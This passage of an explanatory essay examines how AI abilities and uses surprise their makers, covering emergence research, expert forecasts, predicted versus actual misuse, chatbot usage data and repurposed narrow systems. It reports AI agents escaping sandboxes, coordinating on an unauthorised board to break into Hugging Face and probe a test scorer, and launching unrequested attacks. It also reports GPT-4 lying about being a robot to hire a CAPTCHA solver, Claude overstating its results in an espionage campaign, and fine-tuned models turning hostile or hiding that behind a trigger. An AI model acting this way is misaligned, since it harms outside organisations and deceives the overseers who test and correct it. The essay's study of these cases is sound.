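The models in both papers are long out of date, and later work supports neither side entirely. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the scoring explanation on MMLU and a Chinese exam, C-Eval. Scores stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. The same thing happened with the Brier score, a gradual measure of error that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make other jumps disappear.

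*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly as the loss fell. On the other 28, larger models sometimes did worse, performance jumped suddenly, or the results were too noisy to show a pattern. Not all 28 are therefore cases of emergence, but a developer would struggle to predict results on any of them. The trends also depended on the details of the experiment. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one study but went up and down in another that used a different number of answer choices.

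*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows simple laws when researchers control how they train the models. So a company is probably better placed to predict its own next model than an outsider who compares models from several companies.

Luck may explain some of the jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines details such as the starting weights. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that succeeded on the longer numbers and one that failed. The share that succeeded generally rose gradually with size. Because of the cost, researchers usually train only one model at each size,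 so they may by chance get a failure at one size and a success at the next, and conclude that the larger size made the ability possible. The two groups remained when the team switched to a gradual measure of error, so scoring alone cannot explain them.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at different times in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models. Each ability appeared as the model learned a new attention pattern, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. Copying the new patterns into a version saved just before the jump gave that version most of the ability. This is good evidence that something in the model changed quickly. But the largest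 model had 410 million parameters, about 400 times fewer than GPT-3, and repeating the experiment on a leading model would be very expensive.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps in ability but not all. Researchers do not yet know which jumps reflect real internal changes. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities. A developer may therefore be able to predict the loss exactly but still have to train the model to find out what it can do.

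Whether an ability appears suddenly also matters less here than the long dispute about it might suggest. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that researchers use "emergence" both for sudden jumps and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Predicting reoffending was the second kind, and it would have gone unnoticed no matter how gradually it developed.

### Abilities that appear after training

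Even thorough testing of a finished model covers only certain prompts and tools. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways to improve what an existing model can do. People can give it tools, prompt it better, fine-tune it on new data, choose the best of several answers, or write software that breaks a job into parts and feeds them to the model.

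Davidson and colleagues compared these methods by estimating how much extra computing power a developer would have needed during training to get the same gain. For most methods it was more than five times the original amount, and for some more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates come from published results on older models, and a method that helps greatly with one task may do little for another. Still, they show why a test result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

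Choosing among several answers is the easiest case to calculate. In the ten-step example, a model with p = 0.80 completes the task 11% of the time, so the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 68%. The user has to recognise the good attempt, which is fairly easy for a program that either runs or crashes and much harder for a medical diagnosis.

Prompting can make a similar difference. Wei and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before answering. It beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. A developer who tried it only on a small model could reasonably have dismissed it, and would then have underestimated what a larger model could do.

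A finite set of tests therefore cannot rule out a hidden ability, just as it cannot rule out a rare failure. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. Users later find some of what evaluators missed. After ChatGPT's release, for example, two researchers discovered a harmless fault in which the system, when asked to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", defined the word "distribute" instead.

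### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one task can change how it behaves on very different ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

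In some answers, the model wrote that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice to someone who had only said they were bored. On eight questions the team had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, which here means hostile to people or harmful to the user. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

In comparison experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the users in the examples requested it for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the apparent intention behind the code, as well as the code itself. The team also trained a model to write unsafe code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. Its other answers then became misaligned only when the trigger was present,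 so a tester who did not know about the trigger could easily have passed the model as safe.

Other groups have since reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models from three families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI also produced the effect through reinforcement learning. They traced it largely to internal patterns associated with unsavoury characters, and restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples.

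The rates come from training data that researchers deliberately made bad, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary business would run into the problem. The problem also appears to take little effort to fix. But a company that fine-tunes a model to write code could miss it, because the company would test the model's code and might have no reason to ask the model about anything else.

### How well experts have predicted progress

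Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told University of Toronto Magazine that in 2019 he would have said deep learning could do many amazing things but could not reason. Memories like this are only weak evidence about foresight in general. Forecasts written down in advance are more useful because others can check them.

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected many such forecasts. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The two groups were about equally accurate over the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, but forecasts of AI progress were generally too low. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that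 language models did much better than participants had expected on MMLU, the mathematics test MATH and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. The superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

Experts were still underestimating progress at the end of 2025. In a survey that the institute describes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute warns that the problems change over time, so later scores might be lower. According to a comment below the post, the section had only 15 problems, so each one changed the score by almost seven percentage points. The comment adds that GPT-5.2 solved five problems,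 while the best earlier models solved one each and three different ones between them.

Another survey, from April and May 2026, asked people to forecast the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. When the survey opened, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the record at 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was above the public's median forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

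Forecasts about AI can be too high as well as too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a forecasting exercise for 2025. The combined predictions were about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how prominent AI would become as a public issue.

Some well-known predictions about machines taking over human work were also far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Tests measure only part of a job, so forecasters can underestimate progress on tests and still overestimate how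 soon machines will replace workers.

All these forecasts concern abilities that somebody had already thought to measure. They show how badly experts can misjudge when a known ability will arrive, and in most of the recent errors on AI tests, experts expected it later than it came. A survey could not have asked when a language model would learn to predict reoffending from a short description until someone had thought of that ability.

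## Which uses and actions came as a surprise?

OpenAI also listed the uses it expected for GPT-2 (a smaller predecessor of GPT-3) in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. Enough time has passed to compare these lists with what happened. Someone at the company may have thought of a use that was left off a list, so the lists are a better guide to what OpenAI was preparing for than to everything its staff could imagine.

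### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, anticipated writing assistants, more capable dialogue agents, machine translation and better speech recognition. It also named four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). It acknowledged that there could be "other applications we can't yet anticipate".

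A year later, Brown and colleagues expected GPT-3 to help with programming, grammar, game stories, search engines and answering questions. They added fraudulent academic essays and the abuse of legal and government processes to the list of possible misuses. They also warned that misuse is hard to anticipate, because people often use a model in a setting its researchers never had in mind.

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to probe it. The company published the results in a system card (an account of a model's risks and safeguards), which it appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). By then its list of harms had grown:

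| Harm | Listed for GPT-2, 2019 | Listed for GPT-3, 2020 | Listed for GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and misleading news | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phishing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help with making weapons | No | No | Yes |
| Agents taking risky actions | No | No | Yes |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | No | No | Barely |

OpenAI conceded in the card that its choice of experts had shaped the results. Most of these experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the company thought it had probably favoured risks that already worried academics and AI firms.

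### GPT-2's staged release

With GPT-2, OpenAI tried to learn about misuse before it became serious. The company first released a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model, which has 1.5 billion. In May 2019 it adopted what it called a staged release, putting out a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, might still change the plan.

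In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Critics claimed that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get attention.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI and its partners found no large-scale misuse of GPT-2 over the nine months. They watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. People there discussed misusing the model, mostly while it was in the news, but few seemed to have the skill to do it. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge fake news articles that the model had written. Readers found hand-picked articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions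 the figure was around 75%, similar to that for real *New York Times* articles.

GPT-2 could already mislead readers, but hardly anyone appeared to be using it for that. Solaiman and colleagues thought one reason was that the model could not produce convincing messages consistently, so someone still had to check its output. They expected somebody to build an easy public interface for generating text in bulk, which would let unskilled people misuse the model, but they could not tell when. OpenAI opened its own public interface, running GPT-3, in June 2020.

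The quiet nine months were therefore weak evidence about later models. They were also weak evidence about GPT-2's best-equipped users, because governments and sophisticated criminals do not plan their operations on public forums, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) adds that a staged release may not reveal every use, and suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access.

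A developer can also lose control of a staged release. Two groups of students reproduced GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model, and one of them published its copy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a quicker case from 2022, in which the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, first offered access to a version running on the company's computers.

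### Which predictions came true

Most of the misuse that OpenAI listed in 2019 has since happened, usually with later models. OODA Loop reports that spammers used an OpenAI model to write a different message for each website they targeted, which helped them get past spam filters. They reached 80,000 sites. After four months, a security firm alerted OpenAI, which closed their account.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance and investment scams in which scammers used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages with fewer signs of a non-native speaker. According to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), OpenAI also banned accounts whose owners had posed as law firms and American officials, as well as accounts involved in a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Cheating on essays, which Brown and colleagues had predicted, became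 a familiar problem for schools and universities after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

The prediction about propaganda was right about the attempts but has so far been less accurate about their effects. In its first report on covert influence operations, in May 2024, OpenAI described five and concluded that none had meaningfully increased its audience by using the company's models. This was OpenAI's own judgment of a few cases, and later operations may have done better. Speech recognition improved, as OpenAI had hoped, but largely through models trained on recorded speech, such as the company's own Whisper, which owed little to GPT-2.

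OpenAI also ranked some of the risks wrongly. In a review of its early experience with misuse, it wrote that it had first directed its rules and monitoring at misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its programming model. It then encountered spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies, both of which had been less prominent in its risk assessments. Spam had been on its list of risks since 2019, so OpenAI had foreseen this kind of misuse but underestimated its importance. The role-play was more plausibly unforeseen, because the early lists covered abusive text that people would post to deceive or harass others, but not abusive stories that users wanted to take part in.

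The GPT-4 card correctly anticipated that people would ask about weapons. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that some received step-by-step guides which OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. It remains unclear how much such answers add to what a person can already find elsewhere. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 shortened some of the research by several hours but often gave vague or mistaken answers.

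A developer may also foresee and forbid a use that it later sells. In 2023 OpenAI's policies barred customers from using its models to offer legal or health advice. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT meant for health questions, though not for diagnosis.

### What people do with chatbots

Misuse reports cover only the misuse that someone detected. For ordinary use, the best evidence comes from large samples of conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses a random sample of messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher had to read them. OpenAI, whose staff carried out the study with a Harvard economist, says it covered 1.5 million conversations.

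Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. The share of use unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70%. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of the study, notes that writing fell from 36% to 24% of use while seeking information grew from 14% to 24%. In about two-thirds of the writing tasks, people asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages.

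Anthropic publishes a similar study of its model Claude, the *Anthropic Economic Index*, every few months. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from a single week in February. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* puts the sample at one million conversations, some from the Claude website and some from other companies' software that calls the model directly. For the June edition, Anthropic sampled often enough to track use hour by hour, began classifying what each conversation produced, and added a survey asking people how AI is affecting their work.

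Claude's users differ a good deal from ChatGPT's. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic put computing and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, at about 36% of use on its website. That is more than eight times the share of programming in the ChatGPT sample, although the two companies count somewhat differently and have different mixes of customers. A developer that used the other company's records to predict its own users' behavior could be badly wrong.

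Most of this use is unsurprising. OpenAI had predicted in 2019 that such systems would help with writing, and Brown and colleagues had predicted programming and question answering. But a topic as broad as "practical guidance" could include both a bread recipe and advice on stopping a medicine.

### Emotional support and companionship

People also turn to chatbots for comfort, advice on personal troubles, and company. OpenAI's early lists barely mention this. Solaiman and colleagues counted chatbots among GPT-2's early uses, but classed them as entertainment. The overreliance section of OpenAI's GPT-4 card is mainly about people who trust wrong answers or lose skills. It also urges developers to consider how a model's tone and "perceived personality" might affect users, and not to imply that the model is human. OpenAI gave emotional reliance its own section in the GPT-4o card, in August 2024.

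The use was unplanned but foreseeable. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed to find that people confided in it.

Estimates of how often people use AI for therapy and companionship vary widely. In April 2025, Marc Zao-Sanders ranked them as the top use of generative AI in the *Harvard Business Review*. In the ChatGPT study, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play another 0.4%. Anthropic found in June 2025 that people sought emotional support or personal advice in 2.9% of Claude conversations, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

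Much of the gap comes from the researchers' sources. Zao-Sanders used posts on forums such as Reddit and Quora. People are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed a spreadsheet, so forum posts overstate how common striking uses are. Company logs are also incomplete. The ChatGPT study left out users who had given their age as under 18, and neither company's records cover Character.AI, Replika and other companionship services. An automatic classifier may also label a message such as "help me write to my sister after our fight" as writing, even though it concerns a personal relationship.

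The share of messages about a topic also differs from the share of people who send them. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 messages in a month, and 1.9% of all the messages, or 1,900, concern personal troubles. Those messages could come from 19 people who write about nothing else or from 475 people who each send four. The logs would look the same in both cases, but if a survey asked people whether they had used a chatbot this way in the past month, 1.9% would say yes in the first case and 47.5% in the second. This may explain part of the gap between the logs and the surveys that Gizmodo cites, including one by Common Sense Media in which about one in three teenagers used chatbots for social interaction and relationships.

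Even the low figure of 1.9% amounts to nearly 48 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people out of 800 million. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their distress, since people already in distress may turn to it because it is available.

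The evidence on harm and benefit is still thin and mixed. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, but the relief it measured was mostly short-term. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have driven the heavy use.

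A trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that clinicians at Dartmouth College built, had a stronger design. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults to the chatbot or a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among chatbot users with depression, much more than in the waiting-list group. But its makers designed and tested Therabot only for therapy, and staff monitored the conversations, so the result is weak evidence about general chatbots that lonely people use on their own.

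The most serious allegations concern such chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. Nobody can estimate how often chatbots help people or make things worse from lawsuits and grateful forum posts. That would take trials of general-purpose chatbots, lasting more than a month and including the people most at risk.

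### An espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported espionage campaign carried out largely by AI. The company said it had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them.

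Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each attack. The operators had presented the work as legitimate security testing and broken it into pieces that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic also reported that Claude had overstated its results, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret.

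Security researchers outside the company questioned parts of this account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses, that defenders normally share so that others can check their own systems. Without them, nobody else could confirm who was behind the attacks or how much the AI had done. Some critics also thought "80 to 90%" was less impressive than it sounded, because hackers have automated routine steps for decades and, by Anthropic's own account, the group relied mainly on widely available tools. The claim that someone used Claude in real attacks is easier to accept, since it was embarrassing for the company to make, but the percentage is best treated as Anthropic's estimate.

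OpenAI had foreseen both the culprits and the purpose. Solaiman and colleagues named state-backed groups as the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2. But the models' abilities changed. When experts tested GPT-4 for its system card, less than three years before the campaign, they found it poor at turning security flaws into working attacks and no better than existing tools for exploring a network. The results may have been entirely right about GPT-4, but they were little help in planning for its successors.

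### Useful surprises

The first lists of expected uses also left out beneficial ones. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it did not mention programming among the applications it expected. By November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues could cite Deep TabNine, a tool that suggests how to complete a line of code. Its developer, a former OpenAI intern, had trained it on about two million files from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The following year, Brown and colleagues listed code completion first among the benefits of language models, and it has since become one of the main uses people pay for. This use was recognised within months of the announcement, which is a point in favour of releasing a model in stages and watching what people do with it.

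A better-documented scientific case began with CTRL, a text generator that researchers at Salesforce, an American software company, released in 2019. Solaiman and colleagues describe how users could steer its output with labels, for example towards the style of a news story or a review. Within months, some of the same researchers were applying the approach to proteins.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of about twenty kinds of amino acid. A program that learns to predict the next token of a text can learn to predict the next letter of a protein in the same way. Madani and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models generate functional protein sequences across diverse families*, trained such a program, ProGen, on 280 million proteins. Labels marked each protein's family or function, as CTRL's labels had marked the style of a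 text. They then fine-tuned ProGen on five families of lysozyme, an enzyme in tears and egg white that attacks bacteria, and used it to generate new lysozymes.

The team made some of the new proteins in the laboratory and tested them. Several broke down bacterial cell walls about as efficiently as natural lysozymes, including one that shared no more than 31.4% of its sequence with any known natural protein. These results are much better evidence than a computer's prediction that a protein should work, but they have clear limits, because lysozymes are among the best-studied enzymes and the team had many natural examples to learn from.

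The Salesforce team took the general learning method used for text and trained a new network on proteins. Other groups were already training language models on proteins in 2019, so the idea had precedents. People who thought of these systems as writing tools had more reason to be surprised than biologists did.

### What agents did without being asked

OpenAI looked for unforeseen actions before it released GPT-4. It gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, to test whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources. The testers concluded that it was ineffective at this. But in one exercise, the model hired a person online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. OpenAI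 chose the episode as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model did such things. Still, by 2023 the company's list of risks included agents that pursue goals nobody specified.

Three years later, agents being tested reached real systems. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that someone had broken into its computers. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably done it while taking part in a test of hacking ability. That month, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had left its sandbox (a closed test environment) without anyone noticing.

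METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation*, published on 26 August, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

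According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up incorrectly, the earliest in April. A harmful software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, after which OpenAI stopped the run. The Associated Press reported that other OpenAI agents had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools.

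All these agents were general enough to find their way around unfamiliar computers. A leak in a test environment does no harm by itself. Deep Blue, for example, would have kept playing chess even with an internet connection. But the incidents differ in how much the test set-up contributed to them.

Anthropic's first three cases were surprising largely because the testers were mistaken about what the models could reach. Cybersecurity tests ask models to break into systems, so the models were probably doing much what the testers had asked, but to the wrong targets. If the company had set up the tests correctly, the same behaviour might have earned a good score.

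The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain that way, because nobody had asked hundreds of agents to organise themselves on a message board or investigate the scorer on another company's computers. To do so they had to combine writing, programming and planning, which takes a general system. Other causes were not specific to general systems. The isolation failed there too, and any system that learns from rewards has a reason to exploit the scorer when a test rewards high scores. Narrow programs also exploit loopholes, as the makeshift radio showed.

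Faulty set-ups do not fully explain these attacks, and the clearest evidence comes from tests in which nothing leaked. The Next Web reported on 28 September that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had run an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking, so ordinary users should see this behaviour less often. A model may also act differently in a simulation than on a real network. Better-sealed tests would protect real organisations from such attacks but would not make agents less likely to attempt them.

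## Are task-specific systems free of the problem, and would building only those avoid it?

The agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026 needed a wide range of skills to do it. But systems built for one job have also ended up doing things their makers never planned, so building only those may not avoid the problem. The best-known case involving a narrow system comes from a small drug company.

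### A drug-discovery program in reverse

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. Its program MegaSyn proposes new molecules and scores them, rewarding useful effects on the body and penalising predicted toxicity. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse such software. To prepare, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues tried rewarding toxicity instead.

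Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (2022) that the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold in less than six hours. These included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, as well as new molecules predicted to be more toxic. The team admitted that they had been naive about misuse. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote, although the company had already worked on Ebola and neurotoxins.

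Nobody made any of the molecules, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The toxicity figures were a program's predictions, and some may be wrong. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, made a broader objection in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. In past weapons programmes, she said, things that looked possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. Urbina and colleagues worried that firms which make chemicals to order face few checks, which would remove one practical obstacle but not all of them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that someone can turn a narrow model to the opposite of its purpose, but much weaker evidence that this would give them a weapon.

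The new use was also very close to the old one. MegaSyn was still designing molecules, and Urbina told Scientific American that the work felt no different from what the company did every day. Anyone who asked what would happen if a user wanted the opposite result would have found the danger. The company's staff had overlooked this one obvious possibility, but they found it soon after the conference organisers raised the subject. The makers of a general-purpose model can ask the same question, but they would have to ask it about thousands of different jobs.

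### From lost children to protesters

People can also put a narrow system to a new use without changing it. In 2018, Delhi's police acquired face-recognition software that the Delhi High Court had allowed them to obtain to trace missing children. On 22 December 2019 they used it at a political rally for the first time, according to The Star's *Police use face recognition software as India protests intensify* (2019), which cites the *Indian Express*. They also ran footage of protests against a new citizenship law through it to pick out people they called "habitual protesters".

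Panoptic's *Delhi Police*, a case study by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, reports that in a written reply to the group the police cited a court decision on missing children as their legal basis but gave police investigation as the purpose. Innefu Labs, which supplied the software, has advertised both uses. In posts quoted by 1619 Education, the company claimed that one product had helped identify 3,000 missing children in four days and that the police had used the same product to identify suspected rioters in 2020.

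The police have kept widening their use of the technology. According to BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest*, an internal police order of June 2022 authorised it for tracing missing children, identifying unclaimed bodies and investigating serious crime, but did not list scanning protests. In the summer of 2026 the police nevertheless scanned a long student sit-in, using newer equipment from other suppliers. Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reports that they later told the Supreme Court they had identified 2,873 people with criminal records there over seven days, and denied any indiscriminate surveillance. BOOM points out that the system could find those people only by scanning everyone else too.

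Something similar seems to have happened in the United States. Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere* describes how the immigration agency once limited face recognition to ports of entry and investigations of child sexual exploitation. In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago sued, alleging that agents had used a face-recognition app in the field more than 100,000 times.

Face-recognition software only estimates whether two pictures show the same person. The police changed its purpose just by comparing the crowd with a different set of photographs. This change was easy to foresee, because a police force can be expected to use its tools for police work, but the problem was that nobody enforced the original limit.

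Drift can also make the original tests misleading, because an error rate that is tolerable for the first job may be unacceptable for the second. A false match in a search for a lost child might send an officer on a wasted visit, but in a riot investigation it could put an innocent person in a cell. According to Panoptic, the Delhi police told the High Court in 2018 that the system on trial had an accuracy of 2%, which is hard to reconcile with the supplier's claim about 3,000 children. Neither figure measures how often the software mistakes a bystander for a rioter.

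Both cases suggest a fairly short set of questions for the maker of a narrow system, such as what would happen if someone reversed its goal or aimed it at different people. A small team could work through these questions in a few days, though they would not reveal every unforeseen use, as the makeshift radio showed. Neither case shows that narrow systems have as wide a range of new uses as general ones, since MegaSyn can't write a phishing message and face-recognition software can't design a drug.

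Some specialised systems are harder to classify. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper on models trained on biological data such as protein sequences, notes that these models have a wide range of abilities within their field. A model that helps design antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Such a model is narrower than a chatbot but broader than MegaSyn. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, from 2025, proposes that evaluators focus on abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic, and test for them before release. This is manageable because biologists have studied dangerous research for decades and know a good deal about what to look for.

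### Narrow skill and narrow systems

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that people pay too much attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do almost everything a person can. There is no agreed definition of AGI, and many people think it is far away, so they dismiss the dangers of AI as well. But someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would need only a model that was very good at biology. The article says that losing control of AI depends on AGI, but predicts that the first society-wide harm will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else.

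This argument is persuasive about skill. The danger of a biological or hacking tool depends on how good it is at biology or hacking, and being unable to do other tasks would not make it safer. The article is less convincing about narrow systems, because some of its examples come from general ones. It mentions the extreme flattery of GPT-4o, which may have played a part in several suicides, but GPT-4o was a general-purpose chatbot, and people could confide in it because it would talk about anything.

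Makers can also anticipate the danger more easily in a system with one dangerous skill than in a general model with the same skill. The makers of a biology model know to worry about biology, while those of a general model may not know that it has become good at biology until somebody checks. Transformer's argument shows that narrowness does not guarantee safety, but it does not weaken the argument about unlisted uses.

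### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

If breadth and skill can each be dangerous, it helps to consider them separately, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) do in the *Singapore Consensus*. This statement of research priorities came out of a meeting in May 2026 and drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It describes AI systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), their generality (how many kinds of task they can do) and their intelligence (how well they do a task). It holds that risk generally rises with each, and that systems high in all three are the hardest to align or control.

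Their examples are a robotic lawn mower, a future self-driving car that is better than any human driver, and AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The table gives their ratings and applies the same definitions to three other systems.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
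| Future self-driving car | High | Low | High |
| MegaSyn | Low | Low | High |
| Chatbot without tools | Low | High | High |
| Current agent | High | High | High |

The mower goes round the garden by itself, but it can only cut grass and is not very intelligent. If it gets out through an open gate, the owner can pick it up. The car has high levels of two of the three properties, since it would have to deal with ice, roadworks and impatient drivers without help. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues still consider the risk of losing control of it negligible, because driving is the only thing it does well. It could not persuade an engineer not to switch it off, or earn money for a new battery.

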